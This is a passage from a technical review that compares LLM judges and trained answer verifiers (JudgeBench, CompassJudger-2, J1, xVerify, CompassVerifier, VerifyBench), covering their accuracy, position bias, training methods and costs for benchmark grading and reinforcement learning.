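| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 50.9% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Prometheus 2, 8×7B | 40.3% | 40.0% | 41 |
| Auto-J-13B | 36.6% | 43.7% | 33 |
| JudgeLM-33B | 35.7% | 38.0% | 92 |
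| Prometheus 2, 7B | 34.9% | 52.3% | 73 |
| JudgeLM-13B | 26.9% | 54.6% | 33 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 25.1% | 59.7% | 72 |
| PandaLM-7B | 13.1% | 29.1% | 541 |

The format should have suited these judges, because all of them were trained to compare pairs. Each also received its developers' own prompt, and Prometheus 2 had a rubric on factual correctness, which fits the task much better than the reasoning rubric used in the 2025 test.

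PandaLM scored so low mainly because 479 of its 700 judgments were ties. Length also hurt PandaLM and JudgeLM, whose context windows hold only 2,048 tokens. The two responses together often exceeded that limit, so the team kept only the end of each, where the final answer usually is.

Most of the other judges' losses came from verdicts that changed when the order of the answers was swapped. Auto-J was inconsistent on 43.7% of pairs, right on 36.6%, and consistently wrong on the remaining 20% or so. When its verdict stayed the same after the swap, it was right about two times in three. It could evidently detect some errors, but the order of the answers often changed its verdict anyway.

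Judge training seems to have helped here. Mistral-7B-Instruct, the base model of the smaller Prometheus 2, scored 7.4% with the plain prompt because it chose the first response in 624 of 700 judgments. Skywork's newer judges scored 53.4% with 8 billion parameters and 57.4% with 70 billion, while their Llama 3.1 base models scored 40.9% and 52.3% with the more elaborate prompt.

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o kept its lead over the older judge families but not over Skywork's judges. Skywork's 70B judge got three more pairs right than GPT-4o at its better score, and the 8B judge scored between GPT-4o's two scores.

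### One question with and without the reference

One exam question asks which muscle is most active when the lower jaw moves sideways to the right. The correct answer is option I, the left lateral pterygoid. Each lateral pterygoid pulls its own side of the jaw forward, so the left one swings the jaw to the right. GPT-4o reasoned correctly in one response but ended with "IIIIi", although the instructions required the same capital letter five times.

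Without knowing any anatomy, a grader with the reference answer can find the final choice, read "IIIIi" as option I and check that it matches the reference. The automatic checker rejected this response because of the lower-case letter. But GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, had the correct option in its prompt and accepted the response.

Now suppose a judge without a reference compares this response with an invented one, which argues that the right lateral pterygoid pulls the jaw towards its own side and ends with "EEEEE". Both responses are fluent, reason step by step and name a lateral pterygoid, so the judge can separate them only by correctly identifying which way the muscle moves the jaw. If it treats muscles on the right as pulling to the right, it will choose the wrong response whichever is shown first. The stray lower-case letter might even count against the correct response.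 With the reference, the judge can easily reject the invented response because its answer is E and the reference answer is I.

Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the right answers and had it double-check their labels. Across 7,000 of GPT-4o's responses to the exam questions, it agreed with the automatic checker 97.7% of the time, and the disagreements were formatting errors like the one above. Without the answers, the same model picked the correct response in only 48.1% of the knowledge pairs.

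The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 7,000 responses include answers to easy questions and a pair requires two consistent verdicts. But question difficulty matters much less when a grader only has to match option letters, so having the reference answer probably explains most of the gap.

### Is judging as hard as solving?

The obvious way for a judge without a reference to tell which response is right is to solve the question itself. To test how closely solving and judging ability are related, Tan and colleagues had four models answer the JudgeBench questions themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the questions and judged 64.3% of the response pairs correctly. The largest Llama 3.1 model solved 57.7% and judged 56.9% correctly. GPT-4o's scores were also close, at 54.6% and 56.6%, but they are weaker evidence because the benchmark includes only questions that GPT-4o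 sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged somewhat better than it solved, with 40.3% solved and 47.1% judged correctly.

Judging accuracy and solving accuracy match less closely within each subject. In maths, GPT-4o judged 75.0% of pairs correctly but solved only 58.9% of the questions. A judge can sometimes spot a faulty step in a derivation without completing the solution. In coding, Claude solved 88.1% of the problems but judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly. Finding a subtle bug in someone else's program can evidently be harder than writing a working one.

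### CompassJudger-2

If a judge has to find the right answer itself, its training should reward verdicts that are right, not just verdicts that resemble GPT-4's. *CompassJudger-2*, from July 2025, moves in this direction. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters in three main steps:

1. They collected comparisons with known labels, along with models' answers to knowledge and maths benchmarks that have answer keys.
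2. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger general model, wrote judgments of this material. For comparisons, it analysed what the user wanted and the strengths and weaknesses of both responses before choosing one. The team generated eight candidate judgments per example during filtering and discarded any whose verdict contradicted the label.
3. They trained the judge on the remaining judgments, with an extra penalty at the one position where the verdict appears.

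The penalty that worked best is

max(0, γ − log p(right) + log p(wrong))

where p(right) and p(wrong) are the probabilities that the judge gives to the right and wrong verdicts, and γ is 10. The penalty disappears only when the right verdict is about 22,000 times as probable as the wrong one.

The developers derive this method from reinforcement learning, but it is closer to ordinary fine-tuning on filtered examples, because the reasoning comes from another model and is fixed before training. On JudgeBench, the penalty raised the 7B judge's score only from 61.8% to 63.1%. That is about eight more pairs judged correctly if the test used all 620 pairs from GPT-4o and Claude, as the published percentages suggest. Most of the judge's ability must therefore come from its data and base model.

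| Model | Type | JudgeBench score in the CompassJudger-2 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | General | 66.0% |
| CompassJudger-2-32B | Judge | 65.5% |
| CompassJudger-2-7B | Judge | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | General | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | General | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General | 23.2% |

On these figures, a 7B judge beats much larger general models, and judge training adds 40 points to a 7B model. The 40-point gain looks inflated. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested both 7B models in *JudgePanel* and measured 63.4% for the judge and 57.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a gap of less than six points. They report accuracy only on replies that their program could parse, so the general model's earlier score of 23.2% may partly reflect replies that could not be parsed.

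The retest also found that CompassJudger-2-7B was right in both orders on only 49.7% of pairs. The developers reported 63.1%, which is close to the retest's single-order score, so they probably did not apply JudgeBench's original rule.

The judges lost little general ability in training. The 7B version scored three points below its base model on MMLU-Pro but more than four points above it on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

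### Judges trained by reinforcement learning

Other teams train the judge on its own attempts. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta (2025) built 22,000 training pairs in which the better response is known in advance. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse response is one that doesn't match the known answer. For 17,000 ordinary user requests, it is a reply to a distorted version of the request. The judge reasons before giving a verdict and earns a reward of 1 if the verdict is right.

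Training Llama-3.3-70B as a judge raised its score from 48.6% to 60.0% on JudgeBench's 350 original pairs, where a judgment counts only if it is correct with the responses shown in either order. During training, the judge learned to write its own reference answer, which JudgeBench does not provide, and compare the responses with it. It still scored below DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general model trained to reason at length, which reached 68.9% in the same comparison.

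The smaller J1 judge, at 8B, remained sensitive to the order of the responses. It scored 42.0% when it compared two responses and 57.7% when Whitehouse and colleagues trained it to score each response separately. Some of that difference comes from the format alone, since the untrained 8B model also rose from 32.3% to 46.3% when it scored responses separately. At 70B, both kinds of judge scored 60.0%.

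In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) also had their judge assess one response at a time. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B to decide whether a response satisfies a stated principle, such as accuracy of information. The labels came from written human feedback. In September 2025 the judge scored 81.4%, compared with 80.9% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, which then led the public ranking. The difference is only two pairs, but it shows that a trained 32B judge could perform about as well as the best general model listed.

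*JudgePanel* trains its judge on written discussions among several strong models before applying reinforcement learning. The 14-billion-parameter judge was right in both response orders on 68.0% of the 620 pairs, well ahead of CompassJudger-2-7B. One of its training examples shows that a correct pairwise verdict may not show whether the responses themselves are correct. Five shirts take four hours to dry in the sun, and the question is how long 20 would take. Both responses answer 16 hours. The panel works out that the shirts dry at the same time, so the answer is still four hours, and declares a tie. The verdict is right, but the panel could also declare a tie between two correct responses.

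### Reasoning models in 2026

General models have improved more than the trained judges. In Subramanian (2026), *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 94.7% on the 350 original pairs with reasoning. GPT-5.6 scores 93.1% with reasoning and 84.4% without it. The paper also quotes 93.1% for GPT-6 from an earlier study. These scores come from averaging the judge's probabilities over the two answer orders before picking a winner. This is more lenient than requiring a correct verdict in both orders, but it can't explain a rise of nearly 40 points over GPT-4o.

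Much of the improvement comes from reasoning, as expected if judging an answer requires solving the problem. Qwen3.5-4B, a small general model, scored 65.6% when it answered immediately and 84.0% when it could reason for up to 4,000 tokens, although the second figure covers only one order.

Specialised training still helps models that don't reason. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026), an 8B reward model, which is trained to give each response a single quality score, chose correctly in 76.4% of JudgeBench pairs. Qwen3-32B without reasoning chose correctly in 61.5%.

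### Adding a reference to the same pairs

Subramanian also ran the most direct test of how much a reference answer helps, using 14 decision models. These models return a probability for each possible answer to a question and write no text, so they cannot reason step by step. They first chose between the two responses in each JudgeBench pair without a reference. Then GPT-5.6 wrote one short reference answer per question, and the decision models estimated whether each response's final answer agreed with it.

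Every model improved. The weakest, Kev-4B, rose from 66.6% to 88.0%, and 11 of the 14 reached between 90.3% and 93.4%, about the level of GPT-5.6 with reasoning. The references came from GPT-5.6 rather than the benchmark's answer key, so some may have been wrong.

The reasoning model has to solve each question only once, however many responses need grading. In a related test of picking a correct response from 16, the decision model Jev succeeded on 90.8% of questions when given a reference answer from GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 with reasoning succeeded on 91.2% when it scored the responses itself. At estimated list prices, Jev with the reference cost about half a cent per question and GPT-5.6 about eight cents.

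## Small models trained to check answers

Answer verifiers such as xVerify train on exactly the task they will perform. They grade objective answers about as well as GPT-4o, and some do better with a small fraction of the computing power. Specialisation in itself therefore does not explain why most dedicated judges grade these answers badly.

### How Chen and colleagues trained xVerify

The training set for xVerify holds 43,204 responses, which 15 language models wrote to questions from 17 benchmarks. Maths supplies 37% of them and multiple choice 29%, with short-answer and classification questions making up the rest. Chen and colleagues prepared the data and trained the models in six steps:

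1. They collected responses with eight prompt templates. The templates differ in whether they include five worked examples, ask for step-by-step reasoning, and require a closing sentence of the form "The answer is ...".
2. GPT-4o and human annotators labelled the responses as correct or incorrect over several rounds.
3. The team rewrote multiple-choice questions with different option labels, such as Roman numerals in place of letters. About half of the multiple-choice examples come from these rewritten questions.
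4. GPT-4o wrote three to five equivalent forms of maths reference answers, including spelled-out ones such as "Two thousand seven hundred" for 2700.
5. GPT-4o rewrote the responses' closing sentences in the same way.
6. The team fine-tuned 14 base models from five families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

The rewriting matters because 55% of the training responses came from templates that required the fixed closing sentence. A verifier trained on that data alone could learn to look for that sentence and compare characters, as a rule-based grader does.

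Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the xVerify models lightly, using QLoRA, a method that compresses the base model's weights and keeps them fixed during training. QLoRA adds two thin matrices, B and A, beside a weight matrix W and trains only those, so that the layer computes with W + BA. In xVerify the thin matrices have a rank of 8, so if W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, B and A together hold 16,000 trainable numbers, compared with a million in W. Training made one pass through the data.

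Full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, gave worse results than QLoRA. On questions from unseen benchmarks, the 0.5B verifier scored 93.0% with full fine-tuning and 95.5% with QLoRA, and a 3B verifier scored 93.4% and 96.3%. The team suspects that full fine-tuning fits the training data too closely.

### xVerify against GPT-4o

Training raised the 0.5B model's agreement with the test set labels from 66.7% to 96.9%, and the 1B model's from 54.0% to 96.9%. Four base models differed by up to 31 points before training and by at most half a point afterwards, so the training data evidently mattered far more than the choice of base model for this task.

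| Grader | Accuracy, test set | Accuracy, unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.39% | 96.18% |
| GPT-4o with chain of thought | 96.95% | 95.92% |
| xVerify-0.5B | 96.85% | 95.53% |
| xVerify-3B (Qwen2.5) | 97.27% | 96.23% |
| xVerify-7B | 97.50% | 96.37% |
| xVerify-14B (Qwen2.5) | 97.16% | 96.65% |
| xVerify-32B | 97.40% | 96.60% |

The top scores are close. The 7B verifier beats GPT-4o's best score on the test set by 34 responses out of 6,122. On the unseen benchmarks it leads by 12 out of 6,468, which could easily be chance.

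The 0.5B verifier gave 42 fewer correct verdicts than GPT-4o on the unseen benchmarks. The whole shortfall was in maths, where it gave 55 fewer, while it gave 13 more on the other three question types combined. Larger verifiers closed the gap in maths, which suggests that recognising equivalent expressions takes more capacity than a very small model has.

xVerify also had advantages that GPT-4o did not. The test set uses the same benchmarks and the same 15 responding models as the training data. Even on the unseen benchmarks, only four of the 19 responding models were new. xVerify could also learn the annotators' conventions from the labels. Take the question about the global distribution of coal, where the right answer is "(III) thematic map", and suppose a response says "(III) reference map". The prompt that both graders received accepts a response that clearly gives the right option's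 label or its text, and doesn't cover a conflict between them. The annotators' guidelines do: the text decides, so the response is wrong. GPT-4o could only guess at that rule.

### What xVerify does without the question

Chen and colleagues also removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer. This lowered the 0.5B verifier's accuracy by 0.1 points on the test set and 0.2 on the unseen benchmarks, and a 3B verifier's by 0.8 and 0.5 points. xVerify therefore works mainly by matching the response against the reference.

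That is enough for most of these items, but sometimes the correct answer depends on what the question asks for. If the task is to simplify (x² − 1)/(x − 1), the reference is x + 1. A response that returns the original fraction is equivalent to the reference but wrong, because it has not simplified anything. A grader that never sees the question cannot detect the error. The small losses suggest that such items are rare in the xVerify data.

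### Speed, cost and use in training

The 0.5B verifier judged 200 responses in about 40 seconds on one graphics processor. Judging the whole test set with GPT-4o cost $13.09, or $20.15 with chain of thought. At those rates, a million verdicts would take the verifier about 55 hours on a single processor and would cost about $2,100 with GPT-4o.

Reinforcement learning can easily require a million verdicts, far more than most benchmarks need. The choice of grader made little difference when Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards from each of two graders. The model scored 73.0% with xVerify and 72.2% with the rule-based Math-Verify. They report a gain of 18.4% over the untrained model with xVerify, so Math-Verify produced more than nine-tenths of that gain.

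### VerifierBench and its three verdicts

A test on which several graders score 96% can't separate them well. *CompassVerifier*, from August 2025, introduces a harder test, VerifierBench, along with verifiers of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. It describes the verifiers as tools for both evaluation and reinforcement learning. Most of the team works at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also produced CompassJudger, and the paper appeared at the language-processing conference EMNLP 2025.

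VerifierBench adds a third verdict, "invalid", to "correct" and "incorrect". It covers responses that break off, repeat themselves endlessly or refuse to answer, as well as items with a faulty question or reference answer, such as a three-part question whose reference answers only two parts. The third verdict is useful because a faulty question doesn't measure a model's ability. But using one label for both cases is awkward, because a tester would normally count an endlessly repetitive response as a failure and drop a faulty question from the benchmark, and the verdict alone doesn't show which to do.

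Annotators had to give reasons for their labels, and the team sorted the reasons into more than 30 patterns. Many of them depend on the question:

- A response that gives one of several acceptable answers is correct, unless the question asks for all of them.
- An equivalent but unsimplified formula is incorrect if the question asks for simplification.
- An interval with the wrong endpoints included is incorrect, however small the difference looks.
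- A response that reaches the right answer and then abandons it is incorrect, and one that corrects an early mistake is correct.

Some patterns are conventions on which teams could reasonably differ. VerifierBench treats a clearly truncated response as invalid, but under the xVerify guidelines, annotators ignore a cut-off final check if the response had already given a clear answer. A verifier trained under one set of rules will therefore be marked wrong on some responses under the other, even when it has identified the final answer correctly.

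### How the choice of items lowers general models' scores

The team started with more than 1.3 million responses from 53 models. Three general models, the 7B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5, each gave a verdict without reasoning, and the team discarded items as trivial if all three agreed. DeepSeek-V3, a larger general model, then judged the remaining items under several prompts. Those with consistent verdicts went into the training pool. People labelled about 5,000 of the rest, and after further filtering, 2,817 items became the benchmark.

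This procedure makes the benchmark demanding, but it also fixes in advance roughly how well the Qwen2.5 models can do. With two possible verdicts, a split among three models means that one or two of them are wrong. Their average accuracy on split items must therefore lie between 33% and 67%, however good they are on ordinary responses. On VerifierBench the three models score 57.9%, 57.4% and 63.8%, an average of about 60%. (The limit is not exact, because on three maths benchmarks Math-Verify also had a vote and the Qwen models could all agree.)

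Other general models also score lower, since items that are hard for Qwen2.5 tend to be hard for every model. Suppose a grader judges 1,000 responses, of which 900 are easy. It gets 99% of the easy ones right and 70% of the other 100. Its accuracy is 96% on the full set and 70% on a benchmark made only from the hard items. This effect could explain why GPT-4o scores 96% on the xVerify data but 76% on VerifierBench. VerifierBench is useful for comparing how well graders handle disputed cases, but it gives a poor estimate of how often any grader errs in daily use.

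The selection also exaggerates the benefit of training. CompassVerifier's base models come from Qwen2.5, the family whose disagreements determined the selection. CompassVerifier-7B scores 29.6 points more than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but there would be far less room for improvement on ordinary responses.

### The data added for CompassVerifier

The training pool supplied most of CompassVerifier's data, and the team added three kinds of examples:

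- For errors that graders tend to make, experts checked 5,000 labelled items and recorded why verdicts had gone wrong. The team grouped these reasons and wrote templates from which to generate similar cases.
- For formulas, DeepSeek-V3 wrote up to three equivalent versions of each reference answer. An algebra program checked all of them, and specialists reviewed a sample.
- For unfamiliar formats, the team rewrote the grading prompts in many styles and cut out parts of the long reasoning in responses.

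The 7B verifier scored 84.0% without the added formulas or error cases. Adding only the formulas raised this to 86.7%, adding only the error cases raised it to 86.4%, and adding both raised it to 87.5%. Most of the improvement over the base model therefore came from ordinary labelled examples.

The varied prompts seem to have kept CompassVerifier from becoming dependent on one particular prompt. The team tested both verifiers on the hard part of another benchmark, using each model's own prompt and then the benchmark's. With their own prompts, xVerify-8B scored 83.2% and CompassVerifier-7B 88.1%. With the benchmark's prompt, CompassVerifier stayed above 86%, while xVerify did not follow the instructions at all. Specialisation had made xVerify rigid, as it had the dedicated judges, but this does little harm as long as users keep to the prompt it was trained with.

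### Scores on VerifierBench

In the main comparison, "invalid" counts as "incorrect", and all models had to output a verdict directly. A grader that labels every answer "incorrect" would score 61% over the whole benchmark.

| Grader | Maths | General reasoning | Knowledge | Science | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0% | 58.9% | 55.8% | 64.0% | 57.9% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% | 78.7% | 79.8% | 83.2% | 76.4% |
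| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.4% | 81.5% | 80.6% | 84.7% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.6% | 85.4% | 84.0% | 88.4% | 81.1% |
| xVerify-0.5B | 61.7% | 84.0% | 87.1% | 86.3% | 79.8% |
| xVerify-8B | 64.3% | 84.3% | 86.1% | 88.7% | 80.8% |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 76.3% | 88.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% | 85.0% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 79.4% | 89.9% | 92.8% | 87.9% | 87.5% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 84.1% | 92.1% | 95.1% | 91.8% | 90.8% |

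xVerify's result is the more informative one, because another team chose the items and the rules. Both xVerify models still beat GPT-4o, and the 8B model was about level with GPT-4.1, OpenAI's newer model from April 2025. CompassVerifier was clearly ahead of everything else, but it had learned from the same pool of responses and the same error patterns.

The answer types show where each verifier's strength lies. The table gives F1 and leaves out yes-or-no questions, of which there are only 46.

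| Grader | Multiple choice | Short text | Numbers | Formulas | Several parts | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 54.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% | 37.0% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.0% | 64.7% | 31.6% | 22.9% | 44.7% | 43.3% |
| xVerify-8B | 94.0% | 28.1% | 36.3% | 24.8% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 96.6% | 79.1% | 67.5% | 61.2% | 75.0% | 67.1% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 97.0% | 79.8% | 74.7% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 74.6% |

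xVerify owes most of its lead over GPT-4o to multiple choice, which makes up almost a third of the benchmark. On short text it did much worse than GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's F1 on formulas was only 11%, although its accuracy was 67%, because it rejected almost every correct formula. Working back from those two figures, as with the 2025 test, shows that it accepted about 7 correct formulas, while CompassVerifier-32B accepted about 86. CompassJudger-1-32B had the opposite fault in maths, accepting too many wrong answers. GPT-4o might have done better if it had been free to work through the algebra before answering. Chain of thought barely changed its score on the xVerify data, but those items were easier.

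General models were also poor at spotting invalid items. When graders had to choose among all three verdicts, GPT-4o's average accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.7% and GPT-4.1's from 81.1% to 74.4%. CompassVerifier-32B's fell only from 90.8% to 89.4%. *CompassVerifier* attributes the general models' drops to their tendency to miss truncated and repetitive responses. Wrongly accepting such responses is a particular risk in reinforcement learning.

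The team also used its verifiers as graders in reinforcement learning, training the small base model Qwen3-4B. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model scored 34.1% before training. It scored 63.1% after training with rewards from Math-Verify, 81.6% with rewards from the general model Qwen2.5-32B and 82.2% with rewards from CompassVerifier-7B. Unlike in the xVerify experiment, Math-Verify's rules did far worse than any language model. Qwen2.5-32B, nearly five times the size of the verifier, was almost as good a source of rewards even though it had scored only 63.8% on VerifierBench, so a low score on disputed items evidently doesn't make a grader useless for training.

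### A test across four sciences

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared verifiers with general models on 3,989 maths, physics, chemistry and biology questions from university courses and academic competitions. (These are not the Li and colleagues who built Auto-J.) QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, answered all the questions, with responses averaging 4,553 tokens. Two annotators labelled each response and a third person reviewed the labels.

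Li and colleagues gave every grader xVerify's prompt. They varied whether the grader saw the full response or only the final answer, and whether it could write up to 8 tokens or up to about 4,000. The table shows accuracy, then recall, for graders that saw the full response and had the 4,000-token limit.

| Grader | Maths | Chemistry | Biology | Physics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-3B | 81.2 / 56.9 | 95.0 / 96.2 | 88.8 / 90.2 | 91.9 / 92.2 | 89.4 / 85.4 |
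| xVerify-8B | 81.6 / 55.8 | 96.3 / 96.5 | 89.2 / 91.1 | 92.6 / 92.7 | 90.1 / 85.5 |
| General-Reasoner's verifier, 1.5B | 68.8 / 88.1 | 75.1 / 88.6 | 73.1 / 85.7 | 94.3 / 97.7 | 79.0 / 93.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.8 / 74.3 | 88.0 / 93.9 | 81.5 / 83.0 | 95.1 / 97.4 | 84.4 / 90.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.4 / 80.1 | 92.6 / 95.9 | 84.3 / 92.9 | 97.0 / 98.5 | 91.1 / 93.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7 / 70.7 | 83.8 / 93.0 | 83.4 / 92.0 | 95.9 / 97.2 | 84.7 / 90.3 |

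Li and colleagues conclude that specialised verifiers are accurate but miss right answers, while general models accept more and vary in accuracy. The results support the conclusion about general models well. Their overall accuracy ranged from 77% to 91%, while the four xVerify models all scored between 88.6% and 90.9%. Among the general models, Qwen3-32B did much worse than the smaller Qwen3-14B.

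In maths, xVerify-3B and xVerify-8B rejected more than four in ten correct responses, but in chemistry they accepted about 96% of correct responses, slightly more than Qwen3-14B. The 1.5B specialised verifier from *General-Reasoner*, trained on verdicts from Google's Gemini 2.0, was too lenient. It accepted 93% of correct responses, but its accuracy was only 79%, so it must have accepted many wrong ones too. A verifier's strictness seems to depend on how its developers trained it.

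Some of the recall figures are unreliable. The Qwen2.5 models write only a verdict, so a longer output limit should change little. Yet Qwen2.5-7B's recall falls from 93.7% with the short limit to 75.9% with the long one, while its accuracy in chemistry and physics stays the same. The recall figures of the smallest and largest xVerify models also change places between the two settings.

The published physics percentages are consistent with each other only if 876 of about 997 responses are correct. A grader that accepts every response would then score 88%, so scores of 92% or 95% are less impressive than they look. The biology figures similarly imply that the results cover 249 responses rather than the roughly 1,000 described.

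Li and colleagues suggest using a general model to find plausible answers and then a specialised verifier to filter them. This would prevent some wrong answers from being accepted. It can't recover the correct maths answers that xVerify rejects, because a response has to pass both graders.

### General models as graders in 2026

None of the general models in these comparisons dates from 2026, but the newer ones tended to score higher. The tested version of GPT-4.1 came out eight months after that of GPT-4o and scored almost five points more on VerifierBench. Letting a model reason before it answers seems to help at least as much. Qwen3-14B was 7.5 points behind xVerify-8B on VerifierBench, where it had to answer directly, and one point ahead in the test by Li and colleagues, where it could reason first. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

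Benchmark operators have mostly stayed with general-purpose models. Artificial Analysis, for example, uses GPT-5.6 Luna. This choice makes sense for them because they grade thousands of answers rather than millions, and they can change the grading rules by editing a prompt, which xVerify does not allow.

On ordinary answers, a small verifier is probably no more accurate than a current general model that reasons before giving its verdict. xVerify led GPT-4o by half a point at most, and Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025, has already matched it. Small verifiers could still be more accurate on long formulas, sequences and damaged responses, where CompassVerifier was far ahead of GPT-4.1, but nobody has yet tested the newer models on those items.

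The small trained models' advantage in compute is much more certain. Qwen3-14B needed a limit of 4,000 output tokens to score 91%, while xVerify-9B came within a quarter of a point of that score by writing a single word. In a reinforcement learning run that needs millions of verdicts, that difference can decide whether a language model grader is practical at all.
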